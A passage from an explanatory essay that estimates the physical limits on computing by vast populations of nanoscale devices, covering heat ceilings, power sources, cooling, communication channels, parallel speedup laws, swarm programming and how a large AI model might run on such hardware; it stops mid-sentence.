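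Once the population reaches the limit, adding devices does not increase total computing power if each instruction still uses the same amount of energy. For each new device that starts work, another must stop, or all must slow down.

Reversible computing is a partial exception, because slower devices lose less energy to friction. If friction were the only source of heat, a hundred times as many devices could run at a tenth of the speed and do ten times as much computing for the same total heat. In general, total computing would grow with the square root of the number of devices. Devices made from all the carbon in living things could do about 30 times as much computing as the population of 4 × 10²⁶. However, slowing down doesn't reduce the heat from erasing each bit. Erasure could produce about half of the total heat in Drexler's processor, so slower devices would gain little unless they also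 erased fewer bits per instruction.

### How far to trust 10¹⁶ watts

Freitas's formula leaves out two large, opposing effects. Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight, which cools it, and its atmosphere traps heat, which warms it. The formula also treats the surface as a nearly perfect radiator.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a slightly fuller model that includes reflection and a greenhouse effect. They give the warming as

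**ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1**

where T₀ is the original temperature of 288 kelvin, Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight reflected, and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. Spread over the whole Earth, 10¹⁶ watts is about 20 watts per square metre. The model then predicts a warming of nearly 6°C instead of 4°C. To stay at 4°C, the devices could use about 7 × 10¹⁵ watts.

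Even this ceiling may be too high. When Balbi and Lingam tested their model on waste heat from industrial regions, it predicted 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The ceiling for 4°C of warming might be closer to 5 × 10¹⁵ watts, but a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about efficiency.

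Both models also assume that the Earth has had time to settle at its new temperature. The devices might be able to do a large amount of computing before then. Freitas calculates that the oceans could absorb all the energy from burning the biosphere, about 10²³ joules, and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the heat would first have to reach the deep water. If the whole atmosphere kept all the heat released at 10¹⁶ watts, it would warm by 4°C in a little over three weeks.

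Devices on land would have trouble getting rid of their heat even sooner, because a thin layer of still air clings to the ground and to leaves. In Freitas's example, where this layer is a centimetre thick, replicators that consumed the biosphere in six months would make the air at the bottom about 4°C hotter than at the top. If they took three hours, the calculated difference would be 7,000°C. The hot air would rise long before the difference became that large, but the calculation shows that the air could not carry the heat away smoothly. A population could exceed the ceiling, especially in water, but only for a short time.

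The 4°C limit is also a choice rather than a physical barrier for the machines. Balbi and Lingam cite a study suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could be enough to cause a collapse in global biodiversity. A population of machines whose owners did not care about that collapse could exceed the limit.

### Where the power would come from

According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The devices would use 10¹⁶ watts, over 500 times as much. Human energy use would take more than 300 years to reach that level if it grew by 2 percent a year. At Drexler's efficiency, devices that used all the energy people now produce could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ instructions per second.

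Burning living matter would yield 10²³ joules, which would run the devices for less than four months at 10¹⁶ watts. A lasting population would need a source such as nuclear power or sunlight.

Sunlight limits how much computing can be done per square metre. Freitas puts visible sunlight at noon on a clear day at 100 to 400 watts per square metre. A reference device with one face towards the sun would receive 100 to 400 picowatts. Converting a tenth of that into usable power would give it 10 to 40 picowatts, about as much as it needs. A square metre of these devices could perform between 10¹⁷ and 4 × 10¹⁷ instructions per second at Drexler's efficiency. A second layer underneath would add nothing because it would be in the dark.

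Freitas finds the same limit for replicators that float in the air and build themselves from carbon dioxide and water vapour. Devices with a radius of one micrometre would shade each other once their total mass reached about 1.4 × 10¹² kilograms, after which the population could no longer grow exponentially. Relying on sunlight would also slow replication, because with solar cells that are 10 percent efficient, each device would need between 3 and 15 hours to collect the energy for one copy. Devices a tenth as wide would need a tenth of the time.

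For devices on the ground, Freitas assumes 30 percent efficiency and eight hours of strong sunlight a day. If they covered all the land on Earth, they would get about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts on average, which is close to the thermal ceiling. Underground devices would have almost no power, because only 0.05 watts of heat per square metre flows up from the Earth's interior.

Balbi and Lingam point out that solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power or fossil fuel, because most of the sunlight would have become heat anyway. The extra heat comes mainly from light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. For perfectly black and efficient solar cells, the extra heat is about 0.3 watts for each watt of usable power, so the ceiling would be about three times as high. Real solar cells would lose much of this advantage, because the extra heat equals the usable power at 30 percent efficiency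 and is three times as great at 10 percent.

### Cooling a block and cooling a cloud

Long before the whole Earth became too warm, devices packed closely together could overheat. Freitas works out when a ball of nanorobots in mid-air would catch fire. The heat they produce depends on the ball's volume, but they can lose it only through the surface. If each cubic metre of devices gives off D watts, and the ball loses heat only by radiation, the largest safe radius is

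**R = 3εσ(T⁴ − T_air⁴) / D**

Diamond burns in air at about 1,070 kelvin (800°C), which limits the size of a ball of diamond devices. If the devices are very active and give off 10⁹ watts per cubic metre, the ball can have a radius of at most 0.22 millimetres. A slightly larger one would ignite after about 1.4 seconds. The reference devices give off 2.3 × 10⁷ watts per cubic metre, so a ball of them could have a radius of about nine millimetres. It would contain roughly three trillion devices and produce about 80 watts.

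Liquid cooling would remove much more heat than passive cooling. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, a short list of cooling methods, gives 100 watts per square centimetre for passive cooling and 10,000 for Drexler's proposed "fractal plumbing", a branching network of coolant channels. With fractal plumbing, a block of reference devices cooled from one side could be about four metres thick. Freitas estimates that Drexler's processors would dissipate about 10¹² watts per cubic metre at full speed, so a block made entirely of them could be only a tenth of a millimetre thick.

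A block that uses a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, could perform 10²⁵ instructions per second at Drexler's efficiency. Ten square metres of surface would be enough to cool it, but water that warms by 10°C on its way through the block would have to flow at about 24 tonnes per second, like a small river. Reaching the global ceiling would take ten million such blocks.

Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, show that no cooling method can entirely remove the limit that waste heat places on computers. The heat from each bit that a computer erases must leave through its outer surface, and every cooling method has a maximum heat flow per square metre. Beyond a certain thickness, adding more layers of ordinary processors is therefore useless.

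Reversible processors can make some use of the extra thickness. Earley (2020) proves in *Engines of Parsimony* that the computing rate of ordinary machines grows at best in proportion to their surface area A, while reversible machines can reach a rate proportional to √(AV), where V is the volume. This follows from the same trade-off between speed and heat that applies to the whole Earth. If every dimension of a computer doubles, an ordinary machine can do up to four times as much computing, and a reversible one about 5.7 times as much. Frank and Knight estimate that a reversible nanocomputer only a few micrometres across could outperform any possible irreversible machine of the same size.

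Dispersed devices shed heat much more easily. A reference device floating alone in still air would be less than a thousandth of a degree warmer than its surroundings. If the three trillion devices in the nine-millimetre ball spread out through an ordinary room, they would heat it less than one person does. However, spreading out doesn't raise the limit for the Earth as a whole, because all the heat still has to leave through the top of the same atmosphere. It also separates the devices, which touch in the ball. In the room, each would be about a quarter of a millimetre from its nearest neighbour, some 250 times its own width.

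## How small devices could exchange information

Devices can work together as one computer only if they can exchange information. How well they can do this depends mainly on the distance between them. Devices that touch might send each other hundreds of thousands of bits per second. At a distance of 100 micrometres, the reference device's 23 picowatts would be enough to send about 2,000 bits per second by sound. Messages travelling farther would need to be relayed by other devices or by larger stations.

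Every link has a *latency*, the time a message takes to arrive, and a *bandwidth*, the number of bits it can carry per second. Because small devices have so little power, their bandwidth often depends on the energy needed to send each bit.

### Released molecules

Cells often communicate by releasing molecules that drift until they reach a receiver. Random collisions push each molecule about, a process called diffusion, and the typical time to travel a distance L is

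**t = L² / 6D**

D is the diffusion coefficient, about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for a small molecule in water. Such a molecule takes about 0.02 seconds to travel 10 micrometres, three minutes for a millimetre, five hours for a centimetre and five years for a metre.

Bandwidth also falls with the square of the distance. If the sender switches on and off faster than the molecules can make the trip, the signals blur together. Bryant and Machta (2022), in *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, calculate that the energy required then rises exponentially. By their formula, a small molecule in water can carry about 160 on-off cycles per second over one micrometre, but only about one per minute over 100 micrometres.

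They also calculate the least energy that a slower signal needs:

**energy per bit = (4 ln 2 / π) × kT × r² / (s₁ × s₂)**

Here r is the distance, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the sender and receiver. For a sender and receiver 10 nanometres in size and a micrometre apart, this comes to about 10,000 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The reference device has enough power to send about 600,000 such bits per second, but diffusion over this distance is so slow that only a few hundred would get through.

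Experiments have used much larger equipment. *Talking Ink* (Wietfeld, Duvva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that injects cyan, magenta and yellow printer ink into water flowing through a tube 1.6 millimetres wide. A light sensor downstream estimates how much of each colour is passing, so the three inks can carry three bits at once. The system sent 6 bits per second over about 8 centimetres and 3 bits per second over about 24 centimetres without errors. However, the team tuned the decoding on the same recordings used to test it, so a new message might contain errors. A simpler student version, described in *A Hands-On Molecular Communication Testbed for Undergraduate Education* (2025), reached 0.5 bits per second over 15 centimetres.

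*Closed-Loop Long-Term Experimental Molecular Communication System* (Scherer, Brand and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends data using a protein that light can switch between a bright and a dim state. The system sent 0.6 bits per second without errors, and in another test it ran at 0.2 bits per second for 125 hours. The fastest of the other experiments listed in the paper reached 10 bits per second, but about 8 percent of its bits were wrong.

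A pump moved the molecules in the ink and protein experiments. The ink would have taken about 12 days to travel 8 centimetres by diffusion alone. Devices in a bloodstream or a river could use the current in the same way, but only to send messages downstream.

### Sound

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so it covers 100 micrometres in 0.07 microseconds. *Acoustic Communication for Medical Nanorobots* (Hogg and Freitas, 2012) models robots that would send sound through the body by vibrating their surfaces. Nobody has built such a robot, so all the paper's figures are calculated.

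An object much smaller than the wavelength of sound mostly pushes the liquid back and forth without producing much sound. At 10 megahertz (10 million vibrations per second), the wavelength is 150 micrometres. If a robot one micrometre across uses 100 picowatts to vibrate at this frequency, only 0.7 picowatts reach a distance of 100 micrometres. At 100 megahertz, the wavelength is 15 micrometres and 58 picowatts get that far. Sound at much higher frequencies loses more energy in the tissue, so Hogg and Freitas recommend 10 to 300 megahertz.

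Most of the sound misses the receiver because, at 100 micrometres, the 58 picowatts have spread over a sphere with an area of about 126,000 square micrometres. A receiver of one square micrometre picks up about 5 × 10⁻⁴ picowatts. Hogg and Freitas estimate that it needs about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per bit to distinguish the signal from thermal noise, which would allow about 15,000 bits per second. Allowing for different tissues, they put the rate at about 10,000 bits per second for 100 picowatts, or 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit.

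The reference device could therefore send

**23 × 10⁻¹² watts ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit = 2,300 bits per second**

if it used all its power for sending. At Drexler's efficiency, one bit sent over 100 micrometres takes as much energy as 100 instructions. Hogg and Freitas assume a steady supply of only about 10 picowatts, so their robots would have to save up energy and transmit for a tenth of the time.

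Robots do better in groups. If enough of them joined up to make the receiving area a thousand times larger, they could pick up about 10 million bits per second from the same signal. A larger group can also aim its sound. A wave from a vibrating disc of width d spreads at an angle θ given by

**sin θ = 1.22 × wavelength / d**

For a disc one micrometre wide and sound of 100 megahertz, the right-hand side is about 18. No angle has a sine greater than 1, so the sound spreads in nearly all directions. The beam from a disc 100 micrometres wide would spread only 11 degrees to each side.

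### Radio and light

Much of the research on networks of tiny machines concerns terahertz radio, whose waves oscillate around a trillion times per second. Its wavelength in air is about 300 micrometres, much shorter than ordinary radio's but still 300 times the width of the reference device. An efficient simple antenna is about half a wavelength long. With the same current, an antenna one micrometre long would radiate tens of thousands of times less power. Graphene antennas might reduce the problem, because electrical waves travel along graphene much more slowly than radio waves travel through air, so a shorter antenna can match the frequency.

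Water is another obstacle. *Design of Intra-body Nano-communication Network for Future Nano-medicine* (2018) explains that water absorbs terahertz waves strongly because the waves make its molecules rotate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hybrid Communication for Internet of Nano-Things* (2019) reports that in the body this absorption matters far more than scattering, and that the absorbing molecules re-emit some of the energy as noise. Moving blood cells add more noise by shifting the waves' frequency, according to *Terahertz Wireless Channels* (2021). Terahertz links would therefore suit devices in dry air better than devices in water or living tissue.

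Visible light passes easily through clear water, and its wavelength of about half a micrometre is smaller than the reference device. A beam from the device would spread about 38 degrees to each side, by the formula for the vibrating disc, which also applies to light. If the device aimed perfectly, about one photon in 3,000 would hit a receiver of one square micrometre at a distance of 100 micrometres. Each photon carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so if the receiver needs ten photons to register a bit, sending one would take about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, the same as with sound. A real light source would waste some energy, and a drifting device would often aim badly.

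The light-programmed microrobots of 2025 receive light signals from a separate LED and respond by moving, so they don't show that two robots of that size could exchange light signals.

The great advantage of light is its speed. It could travel halfway around the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres, in less than 0.1 seconds. But the light from a single device would be far too weak to detect at that distance, so the message would have to go through a relay.

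### Contact and wires

Devices that touch can communicate through an electrical contact or a moving rod. For example, the foglets in Hall's utility fog pass data through the arms that hold them together.

The energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends on the voltage and on how much charge the wire holds. Wires in ordinary chips have a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, so charging one micrometre to one volt stores about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. With such a wire, the reference device could send its neighbour 230,000 bits per second, which equals the number of instructions it can execute per second. At a tenth of a volt, each bit would take a hundredth of the energy, but noise would cause more errors.

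A wire confines its signal, but a longer wire holds more charge, so each bit takes more energy to send. At one volt, sending a bit through 100 micrometres of wire would take as much energy as sending it the same distance by sound or light. For longer distances, a solid block could contain light guides, which work like optical fibres. Light in a guide hardly spreads, so sending a bit across the block would take little more energy than sending it to a neighbouring device.

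| Channel | Distance | Latency | Energy per bit | Bits per second on 23 pW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released molecules | 1 µm | 0.2 ms | At least 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | About 300 (limited by diffusion) | Calculated |
| Released molecules | 100 µm | 1.7 s | At least 4 × 10⁻¹³ J | About 0.03 (limited by diffusion) | Calculated |
| Sound in water or tissue | 100 µm | 0.07 µs | 10⁻¹⁴ J | 2,300 | Modelled |
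| Light, perfectly aimed | 100 µm | Under 1 ps | 10⁻¹⁴ J | About 2,000 | Calculated, ten photons per bit assumed |
| Wire at one volt | 1 µm | Under 1 ns | 10⁻¹⁶ J | 230,000 | Calculated, chip-like wire assumed |

### Many senders at once

These rates apply to a single pair of devices when no others are sending. Galstyan, Hogg and Lerman's *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* considers a swarm of about a trillion robots in a person's blood, with a total mass of about a gram. In five litres of open liquid, a trillion devices would be about 17 micrometres apart, and each would have about 800 others within 100 micrometres. If these neighbours took turns on one frequency carrying 10,000 bits per second, each could send about 12 bits per second.

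The devices could also use different frequencies. Hogg and Freitas give each sender a band 0.2 megahertz wide, so about 1,400 bands fit between 10 and 300 megahertz. That seems enough for 800 neighbours, but devices farther away also add noise. A sender twice as far away is a quarter as loud, but there are four times as many senders at that distance. The senders in each further layer of liquid therefore add the same total noise, until absorption weakens it.

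Water absorbs little 100-megahertz sound over the first millimetre or two. If all trillion devices transmitted at once on the same frequency, their combined noise would be about 50,000 times as strong as the signal from one device 100 micrometres away. If they were spread over 1,400 frequency bands, the noise would still be dozens of times as strong as the signal. They would have to take turns, aim their signals, or transmit at low power to their nearest neighbours. *Survey on Terahertz Nanocommunication and Networking* (2019) similarly suggests that, for radio, the density of devices can matter as much as the tissue the waves pass through.

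Molecular signals interfere with each other too, and old ones can linger. In the experiment by Scherer and colleagues, the liquid went round the loop about every 41 seconds and brought back traces of earlier messages. Different kinds of molecule can serve as separate channels, as with the three inks, but the receiver must be able to tell them apart.

### Reaching the right device

A message for one device needs an address. Giving each of N devices its own address takes at least log₂ N bits, which is 40 bits for a trillion devices and 89 bits for the 4 × 10²⁶ reference devices that would reach the Earth's thermal ceiling. Sending an 89-bit address over 100 micrometres by sound would use as much energy as about 8,900 instructions, not counting the rest of the message.

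In a solid block of devices, a message can be addressed to a position. Each device compares that position with its own and passes the message to a neighbour closer to the destination. This does not work well in a moving cloud, because the neighbours keep changing. Devices could track their positions using sound beams from fixed groups of robots. Hogg and Freitas estimate that a robot 100 micrometres away could detect within a millisecond that it had drifted about 5 micrometres, but it would have to use energy continuously to listen.

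A simpler method is to address a whole group, as the passcodes of the 2025 microrobots do.

*Universal Swarm Computing by Nanorobots* (Rowhanimanesh and Akbarzadeh-T., 2021) presents a theoretical design that uses no addresses. Each type of robot releases or absorbs a drug at a fixed rate, but only when the chemicals around it fall within a certain range. The resulting drug concentration is the swarm's output, and an operator can change the program by changing the number of robots of each type. With enough types, the swarm can approximate any continuous function.

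This approach suits tasks such as controlling the dose of a medicine, but the number of types grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten ranges for each chemical, the design needs up to 2,000 types for three chemicals and up to two million for six. The answer is also a single concentration in each place, so the robots cannot use this method to send each other detailed data.

### Passing messages along

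For waves that spread in all directions, the energy needed per bit rises with the square of the distance, so relaying a signal over ten hops of 100 micrometres takes about a tenth as much energy as sending it a millimetre in a single hop. Nerve cells also use relays, as Bryant and Machta point out. Each group of ion channels along the nerve triggers the next, which renews the signal.

Hogg and Freitas consider robots 10 micrometres across that can aim their sound. One robot using 100 picowatts could send about 20,000 bits per second over a millimetre. Ten robots sharing that power and relaying the message could reach about a million bits per second. The gain is more than tenfold because the shorter hops allow higher frequencies, which make narrower beams.

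Relaying is slow, though, when each device has to receive a whole message before sending it on. A message of 100 bits, most of which might be its address, takes 43 milliseconds to send at 2,300 bits per second. With hops of 100 micrometres, it would move at about 2.3 millimetres per second, taking seven minutes to travel a metre and about 275 years to reach the other side of the Earth.

Hops of 10 micrometres would make the message travel about ten times faster, since each bit would take a hundredth of the energy to send. Forwarding each bit as it arrived would also speed it up. Hall's estimate of 50 metres per second for messages in utility fog is much higher because foglets are larger and have far more power.

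Devices also have to carry each other's messages. In a cube of devices with n along each edge, a message between two random devices needs about n hops. For a million devices, n is 100, so each device would forward about 100 messages for every message of its own. A device that transmits 2,300 bits per second in total could send only about 23 bits per second of its own data. With a trillion devices, this would fall to about 0.2 bits per second.

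Larger stations could carry the long-distance messages. Hogg and Freitas suggest stations with a radius of 50 micrometres, which could turn nearly all of their power into sound even at 10 megahertz. In the body, these stations could pass messages to a larger implanted receiver. A worldwide population of devices would also need optical cables or radio links. The devices would have to build these themselves or use networks owned by people, who could disconnect them.

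Such a network would have to be enormous. According to a rule Sandberg gives, a simple on-off signal can carry at most two bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. Visible light spans about 350 terahertz, so a beam using all of it could carry about 7 × 10¹⁴ bits per second. If each of the 4 × 10²⁶ devices sent just one bit per second over a long distance, the stations would need nearly 600 billion such beams.

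Devices can also carry data as they travel. Hogg and Freitas suggest that robots in the blood could pick up a message from a fixed robot and deliver it to another one elsewhere. On a global scale, Freitas estimates that wind would take about 30 days to spread devices around the world. A trillion reference devices, together weighing about three grams, could carry 8 × 10¹⁵ bits if each held a kilobyte, which averages three billion bits per second over 30 days. The bandwidth would be large, but sending a question and getting an answer would take at least two months.

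### A loose cloud or a packed solid

The free-living replicators in the microbot version of the argument would naturally form a cloud. A cloud is easy to cool, but its devices would communicate badly. If the three trillion reference devices were spread through a room, they would be about a quarter of a millimetre apart. Air absorbs 100-megahertz sound almost at once, so the devices would probably need to signal with light. With perfect aim and ten photons per bit, each could send its neighbour about 300 bits per second if it did nothing else.

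Factory-made computers could be packed into a solid and connected by wires or light guides, which would keep signals apart. Each device could have a fixed address. Sandberg notes that diffusion limits signal speed in a liquid unless the system includes special structures for fast communication, and those structures would be solid.

Sandberg compares systems by dividing the time a signal takes to cross them by the time one basic step takes. This ratio is about 0.01 for Drexler's mechanical computer, 1 for the human brain and 3 for the Internet. For a solid block of the reference devices, which take about 4 microseconds per instruction, the ratio would be about 0.001 if the block were a metre wide and had light guides. It would be about 100 million for a cloud of the same width that relays 100-bit messages by sound in hops of 100 micrometres.

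Utility fog lies between a cloud and a solid, because its foglets can link up or move apart. Free-living replicators might also switch between these forms. In the swarm that Galstyan and colleagues model, robots that find a target release a chemical that attracts others, and the denser group can communicate more easily. A population could therefore grow as a cloud, then gather into blocks to compute. The blocks would need cooling channels, a power supply and internal wiring, which drifting devices do not need.

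## When many weak processors add up to a powerful computer

A litre of packed reference devices would contain 10¹⁵ devices and have a raw capacity of 2.3 × 10²⁰ instructions per second. On some tasks it could use nearly all of this capacity, but on others it would be no faster than a desktop computer. The usable share, u in the formula, depends mainly on how many steps have to wait for earlier ones and how much data the devices have to exchange.

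### Steps that have to wait

The *serial fraction*, s, is the share of a computation that has to happen one step after another. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on a single device. The serial part takes a time s however many devices there are. N devices can divide up the rest, which then takes (1 − s)/N. The job therefore speeds up by a factor of

**speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)**

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/s. If s is one in a million, 10¹⁵ devices finish the job at most a million times as fast as one device. At that speed, they perform about 2 × 10¹¹ useful instructions per second, which is roughly as many as one ordinary multi-core processor and only a billionth of the block's raw capacity. Using even half of that capacity would require a serial fraction of no more than about one in 10¹⁵.

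Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an argument that Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made without any equations. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed then were "housekeeping", such as managing data, which seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so parallel processors could make the whole computer at most five to seven times faster. He concluded that work on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves at nearly the same rate.

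The same advice would apply to a population of devices, where adding a few fast processors could raise output more than adding trillions of slow ones. If one of Drexler's benchmark processors took over the serial part of the example, running at its full billion operations per second, the block's output would rise from 2 × 10¹¹ to about 10¹⁵ instructions per second. That processor would need 60 nanowatts of power and its own cooling.

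### Larger problems

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people usually give a bigger computer a bigger problem and let it run for about as long as before.

Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories tested three simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors: stresses in a beam, waves on a surface and an unstable fluid flow. The simulations had serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's law allows speedups of only about 110 to 200. The team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by making the problems larger as it added processors. The parallel work grew almost in proportion to the number of processors, while the serial work hardly grew.

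If s′ is the share of time that the parallel machine spends on serial work, one processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N units of time for what the parallel machine does in one. Gustafson's formula is therefore

**scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N**

With 10¹⁵ devices and a serial fraction s′ of one in a million, the block would lose only a millionth of its capacity. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) reports that newspapers suggested the Sandia team had disproved Amdahl's law. But *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the two formulas define the serial fraction differently. Amdahl measures it on one processor and Gustafson on the whole parallel machine. In this example, Gustafson's one in a million equals about one in 10²¹ by Amdahl's definition, and with those values both formulas give the same speedup.

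Gustafson's reply therefore depends on whether a useful problem can grow enough. Many simulations can't grow indefinitely without taking longer. A thousand times as many devices could handle a three-dimensional grid ten times finer in each direction. But as Amdahl noted, the time step should shrink with the grid spacing. The finer simulation then needs ten times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step can't start until the one before it finishes.

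A group's performance can occasionally grow faster than its size. Herrmann (2024), in *Swarm Robotics and Nanorobotics*, gives the example of robots that have to cooperate to move a large object. For ordinary computing, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) acknowledges that N processors can slightly exceed an N-fold speedup because together they have more fast memory. But one processor with a larger memory would have the same advantage.

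### Traffic across the middle

Even a job with almost no serial part can overload the links between devices. The 10¹⁵ devices in the block form a cube with 100,000 along each edge. A plane through the middle cuts one link for each device in a layer, so 10¹⁰ links cross it. A cube of N devices has about N^(2/3) links across its middle, so a cube with a thousand times as many devices has only about a hundred times as many of these links.

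The University of Utah's *Lecture 14* gives this quantity, the *bisection bandwidth*, for grids with any number of dimensions. If each link carries 230,000 bits per second, as a short wire between two devices could, 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits per second can cross the middle of the block. That is about two bits per second for each device, while each can execute 230,000 instructions per second.

When the block sorts numbers, moving them takes far longer than comparing them. Suppose each device holds one 64-bit number. About half the numbers start on the wrong side of the block's middle, and moving them across takes about 14 seconds. The comparisons, about 50 per device, would take around a millisecond.

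Extra wiring helps, but it takes up space. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) cites a result that any network of N units with a few links each fits into a volume proportional to N^(3/2). Ignoring constant factors, if each link is as wide as a device, a litre of devices could need up to 30,000 cubic metres of wiring. Leiserson (1989), in *VLSI Theory and Parallel Supercomputing*, describes a more economical network called a fat-tree, whose links branch like a tree and get thicker towards the trunk. In theory, a fat-tree can simulate any other network of the same volume with only a modest slowdown.

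Distance also limits how much work can contribute to an answer by a deadline. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* discusses a result by Fisher for processors on a grid that exchange signals at a finite speed. In time t, a signal can travel only a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions, the number of devices within that distance is proportional to t³, and each can do work proportional to t. The total work is therefore at most proportional to t⁴, so a job 10,000 times as large takes at least ten times as long, however many devices are available.

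The limit could be severe for the reference devices. If they pass 100-bit messages from neighbour to neighbour at 230,000 bits per second, a message makes 2,300 hops per second. A computation that must finish within one second could use only about 16 billion devices, less than one in 60,000 of those in the block. A message from one corner to the opposite one would take over two minutes. Light guides would remove nearly all of this delay, but they would have to share the space with the devices.

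Full-size computers are approaching a similar limit. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) predicts that the speed of light would soon limit even much denser machines on certain algorithms. One is the conjugate gradient method, which solves large sets of equations and combines results from all the processors at every step. Gustafson's team used this method for the beam simulation, in which 1,024 processors gave a speedup of 1,021. A good result on a thousand processors therefore doesn't show that the same method would work well on 10¹⁵.

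### Computers the size of planets

Some writers have taken these limits to an extreme by designing computers larger than the Earth, known as "Jupiter brains". Sandberg sketches one called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere 18,000 kilometres across with processing nodes a third of a millimetre wide. The nodes form a layer only 1.35 kilometres thick on the surface. Each node has about 100 links, and only one in 100 of them is long, but the links still take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes.

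Light takes about 0.03 seconds to travel the radius of Zeus. Sandberg assumes nodes that switch every trillionth of a second, so each would switch tens of billions of times in that time. A reference device would execute only about 7,000 instructions. Slower processors therefore lose fewer steps to signal delays, although they also take longer to compute.

Sandberg suggests dividing a very large computer into modules, as the brain is divided. Small groups would react quickly by themselves, and slower, larger groups would guide them. This would suit tasks in which the modules need only occasional instructions, but it would not speed up a chain of steps that involves all of them.

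A more spread-out design has more computing power but longer delays. In Sandberg's Uranos, a swarm of structures orbiting a star, signals between distant nodes take 660 seconds on average, but the swarm can shed enough heat to erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. Bradbury (1999) also favours a spread-out design in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*. He proposes nested shells of computers around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), a later message to the same mailing list, he estimates that a planet-sized solid computer would use over 99.999 percent of its power to pump coolant.

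These are rough estimates from an informal discussion, but blocks and clouds of small devices face the same trade-off. Bradbury thinks the best design depends on the type of problem. In another message on the list, *Ultimate Limits to Computation*, Brown (1999) argues that long delays hardly limit the useful size of a computer, because most really hard problems don't need close synchronisation. That may be true of searches, but much less so of training a single AI model.

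### Programs for weak and unreliable units

Researchers have developed several ways to program large numbers of simple units without relying on any particular one.

*Amorphous computing*, which Harold Abelson and colleagues at MIT described in 2000, assumes units that all run the same program, are arranged irregularly and can communicate only with their neighbours. To create a *gradient*, their basic tool, one unit sends out the number 0. Each unit that receives a number adds one, keeps the lowest result and passes it on. Each unit's lowest number is then roughly its distance from the source in hops. With several sources, the units can work out their positions and form patterns. If some units fail, the numbers usually reach the rest by other routes.

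In simulations, such units have laid out the pattern of an electronic circuit. In 2014, a Harvard team used gradients to make 1,024 small robots called Kilobots arrange themselves into shapes such as a starfish, which took about 12 hours. The method is good at organising units in space, but its speed depends on the links between them. With the sound relays described earlier, a gradient would take minutes to cross a metre.

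*Population protocols*, which Dana Angluin and colleagues introduced in 2004, need even less from each unit. The units have a few bits of memory, no addresses and no control over whom they meet. Whenever two meet, both change their state according to a fixed rule. For a vote between X and Y, the rule can be very simple:

1. When an X meets a Y, one of them becomes undecided.
2. When an undecided unit meets an X or a Y, it adopts that unit's opinion.

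If one side starts with a clear enough lead, all the devices soon agree with it. Angluin and colleagues proved that such protocols can add counts, compare them and find remainders, so they can decide, for example, whether at least 5 percent of the devices have detected a poison. But the basic model can't decide whether one count is the product of two others, so it is much weaker than an ordinary computer.

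If every pair is equally likely to meet, a message from one device reaches a trillion others after each has had about 55 meetings on average. But a device one micrometre across would take over a year to diffuse one centimetre through still water, so the protocol would be fast only in a liquid that is already being mixed, such as blood.

Galstyan and colleagues show how a designer could predict what such a swarm would do. Each of their robots is either searching for a chemical source, calling others to it, or moving away for a while. The equations track the fraction of robots in each state at each place, rather than following a trillion robots individually. This works well when only average behaviour matters, but the result of a long calculation can depend on a single bit.

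Rowhanimanesh and Akbarzadeh-T. prove that the approximation works for their drug-releasing swarm and give a formula for how many types of robot are enough. If the output changes at most as fast as each input, the formula gives 80,000 types for an error of 1 percent with two inputs. With six inputs, it gives about 10¹⁷ types, which is more than the number of devices in the whole block.

The swarm's speed depends on how quickly the body clears the drug. The output comes within 1 percent of its final value after five times a drug molecule's average stay in the body. If that average is an hour, each new answer takes about five hours. Rowhanimanesh and Akbarzadeh-T. tested the idea in one simulation, in which a swarm with a single input and ten types of robot switched between three functions. The average error was 1.2 percent for a steadily rising input and 0.3 percent for one that changed in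 steps. These errors are measured against a staircase-shaped approximation of each function, which for one of the functions can itself be wrong by about 15 percent of full scale. The simulation also assumed that an operator could change the mix of robots instantly, and nobody has built the swarm.

### Running a large AI model

A large AI model fits this hardware better than most programs, because much of its work is multiplication that can be done in parallel. Suppose a model has 10¹² parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and each takes one byte. If each device holds a megabyte, one copy of the model needs a million devices. A megabyte per device is plausible in theory. Sandberg cites Drexler's estimate of about 10 atoms per bit, at which a megabyte would fill less than 1 percent of a cubic micrometre.

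A language model produces text in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. To simplify, suppose the model has 100 layers and each layer is a square table of 100,000 by 100,000 parameters. A layer then fills a sheet of 100 by 100 devices, each of which holds a block of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters. To produce one token, the data would take this route:

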